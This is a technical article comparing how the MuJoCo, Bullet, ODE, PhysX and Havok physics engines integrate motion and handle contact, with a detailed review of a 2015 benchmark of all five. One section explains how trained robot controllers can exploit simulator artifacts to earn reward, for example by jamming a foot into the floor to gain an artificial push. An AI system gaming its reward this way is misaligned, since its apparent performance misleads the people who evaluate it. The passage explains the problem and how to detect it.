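# Accuracy and exploitability of the physics engines MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok

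## How a physics engine works and how the five engines differ

A physics engine is a program that calculates how rigid bodies move under forces, joints and contacts. It divides simulated time into time steps, usually 1 to 10 milliseconds long, and computes each new state from the one before. Game studios use physics engines to make crates tumble and characters fall believably. Roboticists use them to train controllers, since a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage. This training usually produces a policy, a learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions.

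MuJoCo, Bullet, the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), PhysX and Havok are five of the best-known physics engines. Google DeepMind maintains MuJoCo (short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), and NVIDIA maintains PhysX. Erwin Coumans developed Bullet, which many researchers use through its Python interface, PyBullet. ODE is an older open-source library, and Havok is a commercial engine for games.

Researchers use some of the five engines much more than others. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (Kaup, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of September 2023, 3,541 machine-learning publications cited MuJoCo, more than 1,000 cited PyBullet, 288 cited PhysX and 143 cited ODE. Havok was not among the nine frameworks reviewed and is mentioned only as a plug-in for the Unity game engine. If few people train controllers in an engine, there will be few reports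 of controllers misbehaving in it, whatever the engine's quality.

All five engines approximate real mechanics. In a game, a bad approximation might make a crate jitter. It can do more harm in robot training, because the training algorithm searches for any behavior that earns reward, even if that behavior works only because of numerical error.

### One time step

For example, a 1 kg block is 5 mm above a floor and falling at 1 metre per second, in an engine with a 10 ms time step.

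The engine starts with collision detection, comparing the shapes in the scene. For each pair that is close enough, it records a contact point, a contact normal (the direction perpendicular to the surfaces) and a distance, which is positive while the bodies are apart and negative once they overlap. Our block is still 5 mm above the floor, so an engine that reacts only to overlap does not respond to the floor yet.

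Next the engine adds up every force that does not come from contact: gravity, motor torques, springs, and the inertial forces that arise when linked bodies swing around one another. Gravity is the only such force on the block, and it adds 0.098 m/s in 10 ms. With nothing in the way, the block would end the step at 1.098 m/s.

Then comes the solve, in which the engine looks for joint and contact forces that keep the joints together and stop bodies from passing through each other. For a robot with joint velocities $v$, the equation of motion is

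$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $M$ is the robot's inertia, $c$ contains gravity and the inertial forces, $\tau$ contains the motor torques and other applied forces, and $f$ is the unknown contact forces. The matrix $J$ converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points, and its transpose converts contact forces back into joint torques. Standard recursive formulas compute everything except $f$ from the current state.

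Last, the engine integrates, using the accelerations to update the velocities and the velocities to update the positions. The block travels 11 mm but was only 5 mm from the floor, so it ends the step 6 mm inside the floor, and the next step has to deal with the overlap. Engines can reduce the problem by creating contacts while bodies are still apart. *PhysX 4*, a set of 2019 NVIDIA slides by Storey, lists this "distance-based contact generation" among the engine's features. No engine removes the problem altogether, and how they handle the remaining overlap is one of the main differences between the five.

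Solving for the unknown forces takes the most computation because they depend on one another. For example, pushing up harder under one leg of a table changes the load under the other three. Most engines use an iterative scheme called Gauss-Seidel, which corrects one constraint at a time, using the updated velocities for the next, and stops after a fixed number of rounds through the list. PhysX defaults to four rounds for positions and one for velocities, according to the *Rigid Body Dynamics* chapter of NVIDIA's manual for version 5.5.1.

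Stopping early leaves errors, and the order of the list determines where they end up. NVIDIA gives an example in its manual for PhysX 5.4.1. A simulated two-link finger presses down on a fixed box, with a very stiff motor at the base joint and a limit that should prevent the fingertip joint from bending backwards. The corrections for the motor, joint limit and contact overwrite one another. Contact with fixed objects is solved last, so its correction remains and the fingertip joint bends past its limit. More rounds do not help, since none of the three constraints yields. NVIDIA recommends weakening the motor or shortening the time step.

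A force or motion like that backwards-bending finger, which comes from the engine's approximations and not from the physics being simulated, is an artifact.

### How integration creates energy

Artifacts can occur without contact, even in a simulation of a frictionless mass on a spring. Suppose the mass oscillates at $\omega = 10$ radians per second (about 1.6 swings per second) and the time step is $h = 0.01$ s. The real system's energy stays constant.

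The most obvious way to integrate is explicit Euler, which updates position and velocity using only values from the start of the step:

$$x' = x + h v, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

Put these into the energy per unit mass, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. The cross terms cancel, and what remains is

$$E' = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E = 1.01\,E$$

At 100 steps per second, an energy gain of one per cent per step multiplies the spring's energy by $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, every second. After ten seconds, the spring has about 21,000 times the energy it started with.

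Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, $x' = x + h v'$. The energy still varies, but a closely related quantity, $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$, has the same value after every step, which keeps the energy within a fixed range. If the spring starts stretched and at rest, its energy stays between about 95% and 105% of the starting value, however long the simulation runs. Each step takes the same amount of computation as in explicit Euler. In *Computation*, the manual chapter on MuJoCo's algorithms (as of May 2024), the developers say they never implemented explicit Euler because the semi-implicit form is "strictly better".

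The bounded band applies to a spring with a small enough step, and fails when $h\omega$ exceeds 2. It is not guaranteed for a walking robot with motors, friction and impacts.

Fully implicit Euler evaluates the forces at the end of the step, which means solving an equation for them. On the same spring, it divides the energy by 1.01 at each step, leaving 37% after a second. The engine's designers therefore have to choose which kind of error to accept. Methods that lose energy are popular because they are stable, and a controller cannot draw on the lost energy to move. However, the loss can still badly distort how much effort a motion appears to take.

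MuJoCo offers several integrators that are only partly implicit. Two of them, "implicit" and the later "implicitfast", treat forces as implicit in velocity only. In effect they replace the inertia $M$ by $M - hD$, where $D$ describes how the forces change with velocity. Damping makes $D$ negative, so the subtraction acts like extra inertia and keeps a strong damper from overshooting within one step. "Implicit" includes all forces except those from contacts and other constraints. "Implicitfast" also leaves out the terms for rotating linkages and needs less computation. It is recommended for all new models and is due to become the default, according to the release notes that introduced it, in the copy kept by PyUp. The plain "Euler" option is semi-implicit and treats only joint damping implicitly.

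MuJoCo also has a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4), which evaluates the forces four times per step. On the spring above, it loses about 1.5 millionths of the energy per second. The MuJoCo developers describe the same pattern in a complicated frictionless pendulum, which diverges quickly under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under implicit, and conserves energy well under RK4. They also warn that RK4 can be much less stable than the implicit methods when large forces depend on velocity. According to the development version of the manual, a new opt-in integrator called "discrete" solves the constraints directly in discrete time to keep very stiff elements stable.

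### The gyroscopic term

Rotation adds a complication that a spring does not have. For a free body with inertia $I$ and angular velocity $\omega$ (here a vector), Euler's equation in the body's own frame is

$$I\dot{\omega} + \omega \times (I\omega) = \text{torque}$$

The second part on the left is the gyroscopic term, which couples the body's spin about its different axes. It vanishes for a spinning ball, but for a wing nut or a phone it produces the Dzhanibekov effect, in which an object spinning about its middle axis keeps flipping over. An engine that omits the term keeps such an object spinning steadily about one fixed direction, which looks stable on screen but violates conservation of angular momentum.

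Game developers have had a practical reason to leave out the gyroscopic term because integrating it carelessly adds energy and makes fast-spinning objects unstable. PhysX therefore makes the term optional. NVIDIA describes gyroscopic forces as unnecessary in many cases and provides a flag to turn them on for flywheels and similar problems. NVIDIA's *PxRigidBodyFlag* reference page for version 5.3.0 lists the flag, but some older releases didn't have it.

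Even in MuJoCo, which includes the term by default, the developers keep changing how the term is integrated. In 2024 their example of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope diverged under implicitfast and was stable under implicit. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records three further changes within four months. Version 3.7.0, in April, introduced a midpoint rule that conserved the kinetic energy of a free spinning body to machine precision. Version 3.8.1, in May, restricted the rule because it caused energy gain with contacts and in fluids. Version 3.11.0, in July, replaced it. Spinning free bodies no longer gain energy under implicitfast, but tumbling is now mildly damped, and the developers recommend RK4 for long-run conservation. A claim that MuJoCo conserves energy therefore means little unless it specifies the version and integrator.

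### Hard contact, soft contact and leftover overlap

An engine with hard contact allows no overlap between bodies. If $r$ is the distance between two surfaces and $f$ is the force pushing them apart, hard contact means that $r \ge 0$, $f \ge 0$ and $r f = 0$. The last condition, called complementarity, means that the force can be nonzero only when the surfaces touch. The standard formulation built on it is the linear complementarity problem, or LCP.

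Friction makes this much harder. Under Coulomb's law, the sideways force can point in any direction but can't exceed the normal force times the friction coefficient $\mu$. The permitted forces form a cone in three dimensions. Many engines use a four-sided pyramid instead, which takes less computation because each sideways axis has its own simple limit. The pyramid's geometry makes the limit along the diagonals 41% too high if the pyramid encloses the cone and 29% too low if it sits inside. Tests have measured the effect on sliding objects.

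With friction, the LCP is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves its worst cases quickly. The MuJoCo developers complain that popular engines deal with this by using "poorly-documented shortcuts" whose equations of motion are difficult to characterise. They concede that an NP-hard problem may still be solved quickly in practice. MuJoCo drops complementarity and uses soft contact, in which bodies may overlap slightly and the engine pushes them apart over several time steps. This makes the solve a convex optimisation problem, with a single minimum that standard methods find reliably. The default Newton solver usually needs two or three iterations.

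MuJoCo's *Modeling*, from the manual for version 3.3.0, gives the resulting contact law. Along each contact direction, approximately,

$$a_c + d\,(b v + k r) = (1 - d)\,a_u$$

The unforced acceleration $a_u$ is the acceleration the bodies would have without contact, and $a_c$ is their actual acceleration. The distance $r$ is negative when the bodies overlap, $v$ is its rate of change, and $k$ and $b$ are the stiffness and damping of a virtual spring. The impedance $d$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the contact can act, from almost no effect near 0 to making the bodies follow the virtual spring almost exactly near 1.

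By default $d$ rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at 1 mm of overlap, and the spring has a time constant of 20 ms with no bounce. For a constant $d$ the resting overlap has the size

$$|r| = |a_u|\,(1 - d)\,T^2$$

with $T$ the time constant. A body resting under gravity with $d = 0.95$ sinks 0.2 mm, and with $d = 0.9$ it sinks 0.4 mm. The engine also keeps $T$ at no less than twice the time step, unless the user turns off that safeguard, so a user who wants long steps has to accept softer ground.

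MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact on the grounds that real materials deform and that engineers usually make a robot's feet and fingertips soft on purpose. That is a fair argument for some softness, but a weaker one for the default values. Mass does not appear in the formula for $|r|$, so a coin and an engine block sink equally far into a MuJoCo floor, whereas the engine block would sink further into real rubber.

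In the same equation, MuJoCo (with its exact cone) sets $r$ to zero in friction directions, so nothing there depends on where the body started. A steady sideways pull therefore makes the body creep at a steady speed, $v = (1-d)\,a_u / (d\,b)$. At the default settings, that is roughly a millimetre per second for each m/s² of pull. The robotics group RSL at ETH Zurich saw something similar when it benchmarked MuJoCo 1.5 against its own engine, RaiSim. The feet of its four-legged robot ANYmal slipped steadily until the group turned on an extra no-slip setting.

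ODE and Bullet start from hard contact and repair leftover overlap with the error reduction parameter, or ERP. It is the fraction of the position error that the engine tries to remove in one step. For an overlap of depth $p$, the solver demands a separating speed of at least

$$v_{\text{sep}} = \text{ERP} \times p / h$$

With an ERP of 0.2, the block that ended up 6 mm inside the floor leaves at 0.12 m/s. It keeps that speed after it is free, so the simulation has added energy that a real floor would not supply. With a shorter time step, the same overlap makes the block leave faster, because $h$ is in the denominator. RSL, ETH Zurich set ERP to zero in most of its tests because, it argued, the artificial force preserves neither energy nor momentum. This is right about energy, but between two free bodies the correcting pushes are equal and opposite, so their total linear momentum is conserved.

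If ERP is set to zero, overlaps and joint errors remain and can accumulate. Another setting, constraint force mixing (CFM), lets a constraint give way in proportion to the force on it. ERP and CFM together are equivalent to a spring and damper, so ODE and Bullet users can have soft contact too, and "hard" and "soft" describe an engine's default behavior more than a fixed property.

PhysX's position rounds include the overlap error and produce the velocities that move the bodies. Its velocity rounds then solve again without that error, and the engine carries only these second velocities into the next step. This method, called split impulse, lets an engine push bodies apart without leaving them with extra speed. NVIDIA points out that a body's reported velocity may not match the distance it just moved. A policy that observes both therefore gets slightly inconsistent data about the same motion.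 The method also prevents extra speed only if the velocity rounds run. NVIDIA says developers can often skip them with its newer solver, except in scenes that begin with large geometric errors.

### Joint coordinates and Cartesian coordinates

The last big design choice is how to describe a robot. In Cartesian coordinates, six numbers give the position and rotation of each link, and joints are constraints that the solver must enforce. In joint coordinates, the joint angles alone describe the robot. An arm with six links and six hinges needs 36 numbers and 30 constraints in Cartesian coordinates, but only six numbers and no constraints in joint coordinates.

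When the solver stops early in Cartesian coordinates, the leftover error makes joints drift apart, and the engine needs something like ERP to pull them together again. In joint coordinates the links cannot separate, because no combination of joint angles describes a separated arm. But Cartesian coordinates suit scenes with hundreds of loose objects, and they need no special treatment for closed loops such as four-bar linkages. MuJoCo can also represent joints as constraints, but its developers advise against this because it is slower and less accurate, "effectively turning MuJoCo into a gaming engine".

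### The five engines side by side

The table lists each engine's design, with the version to which most of the entries apply.

| | MuJoCo (3.x) | Bullet (2.88) | ODE (0.15.2) | PhysX (5.4 to 5.5) | Havok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Joint | Joint for robots, Cartesian for loose bodies | Cartesian | Joint for "articulations", Cartesian for jointed rigid bodies | Cartesian, as is usual in games engines |
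| Contact | Soft | Hard, softened by CFM | Hard, softened by CFM | Hard, with a soft option | Proprietary |
| Friction | Cone or pyramid | Cone or pyramid | Pyramid | Two axes, solved separately or together depending on solver | Proprietary |
| Solver | Newton by default; conjugate gradient or Gauss-Seidel | Sequential impulse (a Gauss-Seidel method) | Direct or iterative LCP | Projected or Temporal Gauss-Seidel | Proprietary |
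| Integrator | Semi-implicit Euler, implicit, implicitfast, RK4 | Semi-implicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler | Implicit scheme with approximations, optionally in substeps | Proprietary |
| Correction of overlap | Virtual spring in the contact law | ERP | ERP | Split impulse | Proprietary |
| Gyroscopic term | Always on | On by default in the newer interface | Optional | Optional | Proprietary |
| Original purpose | Robotics, biomechanics and control | Games and film effects | General rigid-body simulation, including games | Games | Games |

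PhysX has changed the most. NVIDIA's *PhysX SDK 4.0 Available Now* announced joint-coordinate robots ("reduced coordinate articulations") as a new feature, and OSnews' *Announcing PhysX SDK 4.0, an open source physics engine* (2018) dates the release to 20 December 2018. Some research papers still describe PhysX as a purely Cartesian engine, which has been wrong since version 4.0. According to the 5.4.1 manual, articulations use reduced coordinates and have zero joint error by design. PhysX still uses the Cartesian method for robots built from separate bodies and joints. Because "PhysX" results can come from either of these quite different representations, a careful study reports which one it used.

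Version 4.0 also introduced the Temporal Gauss-Seidel solver, or TGS. (The 5.5.1 manual dates TGS to version 5.1, but the 4.0 announcement lists it.) The older solver, PGS, runs all its rounds on the same list of constraints, then moves the bodies once. TGS divides the time step into as many substeps as there are position rounds and moves the bodies after each one, so every round uses updated geometry. PGS handles friction along the two sideways axes separately, which can produce asymmetries when an object starts or stops sliding, and by default it applies friction only in the last three position rounds and the velocity rounds. TGS combines the axes and applies friction in every round. NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration*, a guide for the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, lists TGS as the default and recommends it for jointed robots.

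PhysX added soft contact in version 5.1 under the name "compliant contacts", and the user turns it on by giving a material a negative bounciness. PhysX also follows the games practice of putting bodies to sleep, which means it stops simulating a body whose kinetic energy has stayed below a threshold for a while. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.6 to 5.7*, version 5.7 has a flag that disables sleeping for a whole scene, and requires it to be set when a program reads and writes simulation data directly on the graphics processor.

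Bullet also moved from games to robotics, though the change is harder to date. It began with Cartesian coordinates and later gained a "multibody" solver that uses joint coordinates. That solver was in routine use by version 2.88. RSL, ETH Zurich loaded jointed robots into it for benchmarks and listed joint-coordinate dynamics among Bullet's standard features. As with PhysX, the name "Bullet" can therefore refer to either method, and an old result about Bullet's joints may not apply to a robot loaded through PyBullet today.

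ODE has changed little by comparison. RSL used version 0.15.2, from June 2017, and described ODE as no longer actively maintained. ODE has no joint-coordinate representation, so the RSL researchers had to write their own importer to build robots in it. It mattered to robotics mainly as the default engine of the Gazebo robot simulator. Coppelia Robotics, whose simulator CoppeliaSim lets users switch between engines, notes that people often regard both ODE and Bullet as game engines, and it describes MuJoCo as high-fidelity. These labels are based on reputation and history rather than measurements.

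Havok's developer sells the engine under licence and does not publish its source code. Researchers can measure Havok's behaviour from outside but, unlike with the other four engines, cannot trace odd behaviour to a line of code. The table's entry for Havok's coordinates is based on general practice in games engines and may not match the current version.

MuJoCo's basic design has changed least, but its defaults still change. Version 3.8.0 (April 2026) began returning several contact points for touching convex shapes by default, which the developers say improves stability. Version 3.9.0 (May 2026) redefined the distance settings that decide when a contact begins to push. Some older model files behave differently unless these settings are converted with the formula in the MuJoCo changelog.

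### Three meanings of accuracy

People who call one engine more accurate than another may mean any of three things.

Accuracy may also mean that an engine gives consistent results at different time steps. The self-consistency error is the difference between the motion simulated at a normal time step and at a very small one. The 2015 comparison of all five engines relied on it. Measuring it requires no known solution or laboratory experiment, so the test works on any scene. On the spring, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 2.7 in a second at a 10 ms step but adds only 1% at 0.1 ms, and the test detects this difference. It misses any error that remains as the step shrinks, such as that of an engine with no gyroscopic term, which converges to the wrong motion.

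They may mean agreement with the equations of rigid-body mechanics. Testing this requires a case with a known answer, such as a block on a slope, a bouncing ball, or a system whose energy or momentum should not change. The most common such measure is energy drift, a change in energy that should be constant. These tests would expose the missing gyroscopic term, but they cover only scenes simple enough to solve by hand. Contact with friction may also have no single correct answer. The MuJoCo developers point out that Coulomb friction between perfectly rigid bodies is not well-defined in continuous time, a difficulty known as Painlevé's paradox, and that several simultaneous contacts can have more than one valid solution. Two engines may therefore disagree about a rigid box landing on its edge without either being wrong.

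Or they may mean agreement with real motion, which has to be measured on a physical object with a camera or other sensors. Even perfect rigid-body mechanics would not match real motion exactly, because real gears flex, rubber creeps, and nobody knows the friction coefficient of a particular floor to three digits. An engine can therefore be less accurate in the second sense but more accurate in this one. For example, MuJoCo lets objects overlap at rest, which is an error by the standard of rigid bodies but may be closer to how a rubber foot behaves. Some of the error in a comparison with real motion may also come from poorly chosen parameters rather than the engine, and it is often hard to tell how much.

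Long simulations obscure all three, because tiny differences in contact-rich motion grow exponentially. In MuJoCo, changing only the solver's starting guess is enough to make two runs of many systems diverge. Comparing final positions after ten seconds therefore mostly measures that growth.

### When an artifact becomes an exploit

An exploit is behaviour by which a controller gains reward from an artifact, meaning something the physics engine gets wrong.

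Many artifacts don't benefit the controller. When ANYmal's feet slid in MuJoCo, the slipping hindered a controller that was meant to hold a posture. If a training algorithm instead rewarded a robot for distance travelled, and the robot learned to lean so that its feet crept forward without stepping, the same artifact would be an exploit. The effects of ERP can also be either a hindrance or an exploit. When the engine throws a foot out of the floor, the push may knock the robot over, or a policy may learn to jam the foot into the floor on every stride to get the push. The controller doesn't need to intend this, because trial and error will find such a trick if it is within reach and scores well.

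Gaming a badly written reward is different from exploiting errors in a physics engine. If a designer rewards the height of a robot's head and the robot learns to stand on a table, the physics may be flawless. A policy can also fail on a real robot without having exploited the simulator. It may have adapted to a simulated floor that was slightly too soft, earned no extra reward from the softness, and then stumbled on a harder real floor. A policy that exploited the simulator would also perform worse in reality than in simulation (the reality gap), so the drop alone cannot show whether exploitation occurred.

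Better evidence comes from rerunning the same policy with only the suspected source of error changed, for example with a shorter time step, the gyroscopic term switched on or a lower ERP. If the extra speed or height disappears but the rest of the motion continues, the artifact probably produced the gain. If the robot falls over, the result is ambiguous, because a policy finely tuned to one set of dynamics can fail under any change, even one that makes the simulation more accurate. Energy accounting, where possible, gives still stronger evidence. If a robot ends a jump with more energy than it started with, after subtracting the work done by its motors and the energy returned by its springs, the engine added the difference.

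## The 2015 comparison of all five engines

*Simulation tools for model-based robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) appears to be the only published study to run the same tests on MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok. The three researchers, who also developed MuJoCo, built identical simulated robots in each engine. They measured how fast each engine ran, how accurately it integrated the motion, and how long a time step it could take before a robot hand dropped what it was holding. MuJoCo performed best on the robotics tests, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but was the slowest engine on the one test that resembled a game.

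Problems in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge prompted the comparison. In this contest, run by a US defence agency, teams controlled an Atlas humanoid simulated in ODE. Erez and colleagues write that the simulation was "borderline usable" for at least six months of the nine-month programme, and that grasping with a many-jointed hand was a problem for even longer. An experienced, well-funded team had built the simulation, so a single laboratory had reason to worry about choosing an engine.

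### One model in five engines

The researchers described each robot in MuJoCo's file format, loaded it into MuJoCo, read off where the bodies and joints were, and rebuilt the same arrangement in the other engines. A thin layer of shared code then started each simulation in a chosen state, advanced it one step at a time under given joint torques, and recorded the position and velocity of every body.

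The comparison used only features that all five engines had. Every joint was a hinge. Only spheres and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) could collide, with each other or with a flat floor. Contacts had ordinary Coulomb friction and no bounce. These limits made the comparison cleaner but narrower, since it did not test boxes or irregular meshes, which usually touch at several points at once.

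There were four test systems:

- A robotic arm and hand, modelled on the Shadow Hand, with 35 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Springs and dampers in the fingers pull them towards a clenched fist around a capsule while the arm swings about.
- A humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom, which falls to the floor and wiggles there under sinusoidal joint torques.
- A flat chain of five links on frictionless hinges, which swings freely and touches nothing.
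- A heap of 27 loose capsules falling onto the floor, with 162 degrees of freedom and no joints.

The capsule test has little to do with robotics, but the comparison includes it because games developers optimise their engines for scenes like that one. The comparison leaves out tasks that need elaborate controllers, such as walking, because the result depends on the controller as much as the engine. In one earlier walking study, the engines hardly differed because the controller was so robust.

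### Measuring an engine against itself

A wriggling humanoid has no textbook solution to compare with, and its energy and momentum are supposed to change. Erez and colleagues therefore relied on the self-consistency error. They ran each engine at a step of 1/64 ms and kept the resulting motion as that engine's reference. Then they restarted the engine from points along the reference with a longer step, let it run for a short stretch, and measured how far the bodies had strayed. Roughly,

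$$e(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert x_h^{(k)} - x_{\text{ref}}^{(k)}\right\rVert$$

where $x$ stands for the positions of the bodies, $h$ is the step and $K = 10$ is the number of stretches. The answer comes out in metres. They repeated this at every doubling of the step up to 32 ms, which makes twelve step sizes.

They kept the stretches short because in a long run the growth of tiny differences would swamp the integration error.

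Any engine can gain accuracy by taking shorter steps, but it then runs more slowly. The study therefore plots error against speed, measured as a multiple of real time. MuJoCo took 14,500 steps a second on the humanoid, so it ran at 14.5 times real time with 1 ms steps and at 58 times with 4 ms steps. The plots let users compare the engines' errors at the speed they want, even if one engine needs a few slow steps and another needs many fast ones.

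### Raw speed

This table gives the speeds before any allowance for accuracy, in thousands of steps per second on a desktop Intel i7-3930K processor.

| | MuJoCo (Euler) | ODE | Havok | PhysX | Bullet | Bullet in joint coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and hand | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | – |
| Humanoid | 14.5 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | – |
| Five-link chain | 243.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 22.8 | 81.4 |
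| 27 capsules | 3.6 | 23.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | – |

MuJoCo leads in every test with joints, though only narrowly over ODE in the hand test. It comes last in the test with loose capsules, where ODE is 6.6 times as fast.

Most of this follows from the choice of coordinates, because the chain needs 5 numbers in joint coordinates and 30 in Cartesian ones. On the chain, Bullet was 10.7 times slower than MuJoCo in Cartesian coordinates and 3 times slower in joint coordinates. So a good part of MuJoCo's lead on that test came from using joint coordinates, which other engines later adopted.

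MuJoCo's trouble with the capsules came from its contact solver, which used the matrix $A = J M^{-1} J^{T}$ to describe how a push at one contact changes the velocity at every other. For a heap of loose objects, $J$ and $M$ are nearly all zeros, but $A$ tends to have few zeros, and the computing time grew between the square and the cube of the number of capsules. Erez and colleagues also tried an experimental solver that never forms $A$. Its computing time grew in proportion to the number of capsules, and with 250 capsules it was 76 times faster than the standard solver. In preliminary tests it was still only about half as fast as the game engines.

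PhysX's time per step barely depended on the scene, an oddity the study does not discuss. PhysX took about 156 microseconds per step for five links that touch nothing and about 192 for 27 colliding capsules, while MuJoCo took 4 and 278. PhysX was probably spending most of its time on some fixed overhead, perhaps distributing work between processor threads. If so, these figures are a poor guide to its speed in large scenes, or in its present use on graphics processors for large-scale robot training.

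### Consistency

MuJoCo's self-consistency error was orders of magnitude lower than that of every other engine, even for the capsules, where it took the longest to compute each step. PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. The paper attributes this to game developers optimising for stability, meaning that nothing visibly explodes, which can come from artificial damping and other departures from mechanics. ODE and Bullet have only partial curves for the hand because their simulations became unstable at longer timesteps.

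Contact complicates this measure because lengthening the time step without changing the ERP setting in ODE and Bullet also slows the correction of overlaps. ERP sets the fraction of an overlap removed per step, however long the step is. With an ERP of 0.2, an overlap takes about 4.5 steps to shrink to a third of its size. That is 0.07 ms at the reference step of 1/64 ms and 72 ms, about a thousand times longer, at a step of 16 ms. MuJoCo's contact spring has a time constant in milliseconds, so at the default setting its contact response stays the same up to a step of 10 ms.

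Erez and colleagues noticed this effect, writing that as the step grows, the game engines "effectively simulate a different physics model". Their appendix lists 50 solver rounds for ODE but no ERP values, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from ERP. Rescaling ERP along with the step might have made ODE and Bullet rather more consistent. But many users lengthen the step without rescaling ERP, and they would get the results the study measured.

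*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) offers a partial check on the 2015 comparison because it re-implemented several contact methods in one program, so that little else differed. It simulated a cube being dragged across a floor at various step sizes and compared each run with a reference run with a 0.01 ms step. Under the convex contact model, the family to which MuJoCo's belongs, the cube slid slightly above the floor at a height proportional to the step size, and its energy also changed with the step size. Two models closer to hard contact gave almost the same motion at every step size. This is roughly the reverse of the 2015 result, but the test used one sliding cube and a bare version of the convex model, not MuJoCo itself. It therefore shows that the ranking can depend on the scene, not that the earlier ranking was wrong.

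### Keeping hold of an object

The grasping test has the simplest outcome, because the capsule ends the run either in the hand or on the floor. The researchers looked for the longest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule in each engine. Multiplying that timestep by the engine's raw speed roughly estimates how fast a user could simulate a working grasp.

| Engine | Longest step that held the grasp | Steps per second | Resulting speed |
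|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | 6,500 | 104 × real time |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 3,000 | 6 × real time |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | 6,000 | 1.5 × real time |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | 2,900 | 0.09 × real time |

Each step is accurate only to a factor of two, because the researchers tried nothing between one doubling and the next. That hardly matters when MuJoCo's step is 512 times Bullet's. All four engines held the capsule at a small enough step, so they agreed about what should happen. Havok has no entry. Its interface had no way to ask for the angle of a hinge, which a finger controller needs, and none of the workarounds that the researchers tried was good enough. (The raw-speed figure for Havok on the hand is therefore suspect, since a hand without a finger controller was presumably not gripping anything.)

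How much of the spread comes from contact? The fingers' dampers differed between engines too, and this could matter a good deal. A damper applies a torque $-b\omega$ to a link with inertia $I$ turning at speed $\omega$. If the program computes that torque from the speed at the start of the step, then after one step

$$\omega' = \left(1 - \frac{h b}{I}\right)\omega$$

and once $h$ exceeds $2I/b$ the link reverses and speeds up on every step. The study's finger joints had $b = 0.005$ N·m·s/rad. Take a fingertip of 10 grams and 25 mm, which is a guess at the scale and not a figure from the study. As a thin rod hinged at one end it has an inertia of about $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ kg·m², so the damper alone becomes unstable above roughly 0.8 ms, with no contact involved. An implicit damper gives $\omega' = \omega / (1 + hb/I)$ and is stable at any step.

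MuJoCo and PhysX used built-in controllers, and MuJoCo's used implicit damping. The researchers wrote their own controllers for ODE and Bullet, and they say Bullet's was explicit. Bullet has its own damper, which they thought "likely to be more numerically stable", but they didn't use it because its units did not match those of the other engines. The two engines with built-in controllers came first and second, followed by the two with custom controllers. The table can fairly be read as comparing combinations of engine and damper, and it can't isolate the contact solvers.

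Damping probably isn't the whole explanation. Judging from the DARPA contest, where developers had added implicit damping to ODE, Erez and colleagues doubted that ODE could handle time steps much longer than 1 ms on such a hand. Independent evidence also suggests that solvers of ODE's general type struggle with large mass ratios, which the arm and hand had. *Contact Models in Robotics* tests a 1,000 kg cube resting on a 1 gram cube. Methods that correct one contact at a time reached their limit of 10,000 rounds without converging, while Newton's method and others that treat all the contacts together did converge. The finger of a heavy arm pressing on a light object is a milder case of the same problem, but 50 rounds is also far fewer than 10,000.

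### Energy and momentum

For these tests the researchers removed the floor and gravity from the humanoid model and called the result the "astronaut". Its motors can change its posture but not its total momentum. To test energy conservation, they also switched off the motors, joint limits and self-collisions, and started the joints in motion. The chain needed no changes for the energy and angular momentum tests, but its linear momentum is not constant because it pulls on the hinge that anchors it.

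MuJoCo with Runge-Kutta integration (RK4) conserved energy orders of magnitude better than anything else tested. RK4 also accounted for MuJoCo's large lead in consistency on the chain test, but it did not seem to help on the hand, humanoid or capsule tests.

High-order methods need smooth forces to reach their full accuracy. When forces are smooth, halving the step divides the error of a fourth-order method such as RK4 by 16 and that of Euler's method by 2. But when a foot lands partway through a step, the contact force switches on abruptly, and the simulated time of contact is off by some fraction of the step. That timing error shrinks only in proportion to the step, whichever integrator the engine uses. In a scene with frequent contacts, RK4 therefore takes about four times as much computation as Euler for the same first-order accuracy.

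The results for angular momentum were mixed. ODE did very well on the astronaut test even though it uses a form of Euler integration. "Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics" attributes this to ODE's semi-implicit treatment of the gyroscopic term.

The Cartesian engines clearly won on linear momentum, for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. The total is

$$P = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

and a Cartesian engine stores the link velocities $v_i$ directly. A joint gives one link an impulse $j$ and its neighbour $-j$, which cancel in the sum. They cancel even if the solver has got $j$ badly wrong. In joint coordinates the same total is $P = A(q)\,\dot q$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the joint angles $q$. The engine updates the angles and the joint velocities $\dot q$ approximately, the two approximations don't quite match, and $P$ drifts. Cartesian engines even became more accurate with longer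 steps. Presumably only rounding error was left, and fewer steps mean fewer roundings.

This advantage is real but easy to achieve, because a Cartesian engine would score almost perfectly on linear momentum even if its robot's joints were pulling apart.

In *Dojo*, Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) repeated the astronaut test with MuJoCo and their own engine, Dojo, at time steps from 1 to 100 ms. They measured momentum after one second of random motor torques, and energy over the 100 seconds after the torques stopped. MuJoCo's momentum and energy drifted in every case. Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision, and its energy oscillated slightly without drifting. Dojo uses Cartesian coordinates, as the 2015 result would suggest, but these alone would not have prevented the energy drift. It also uses a variational integrator, a method derived from the principle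 of least action so that it obeys the conservation laws.

### The developers as judges

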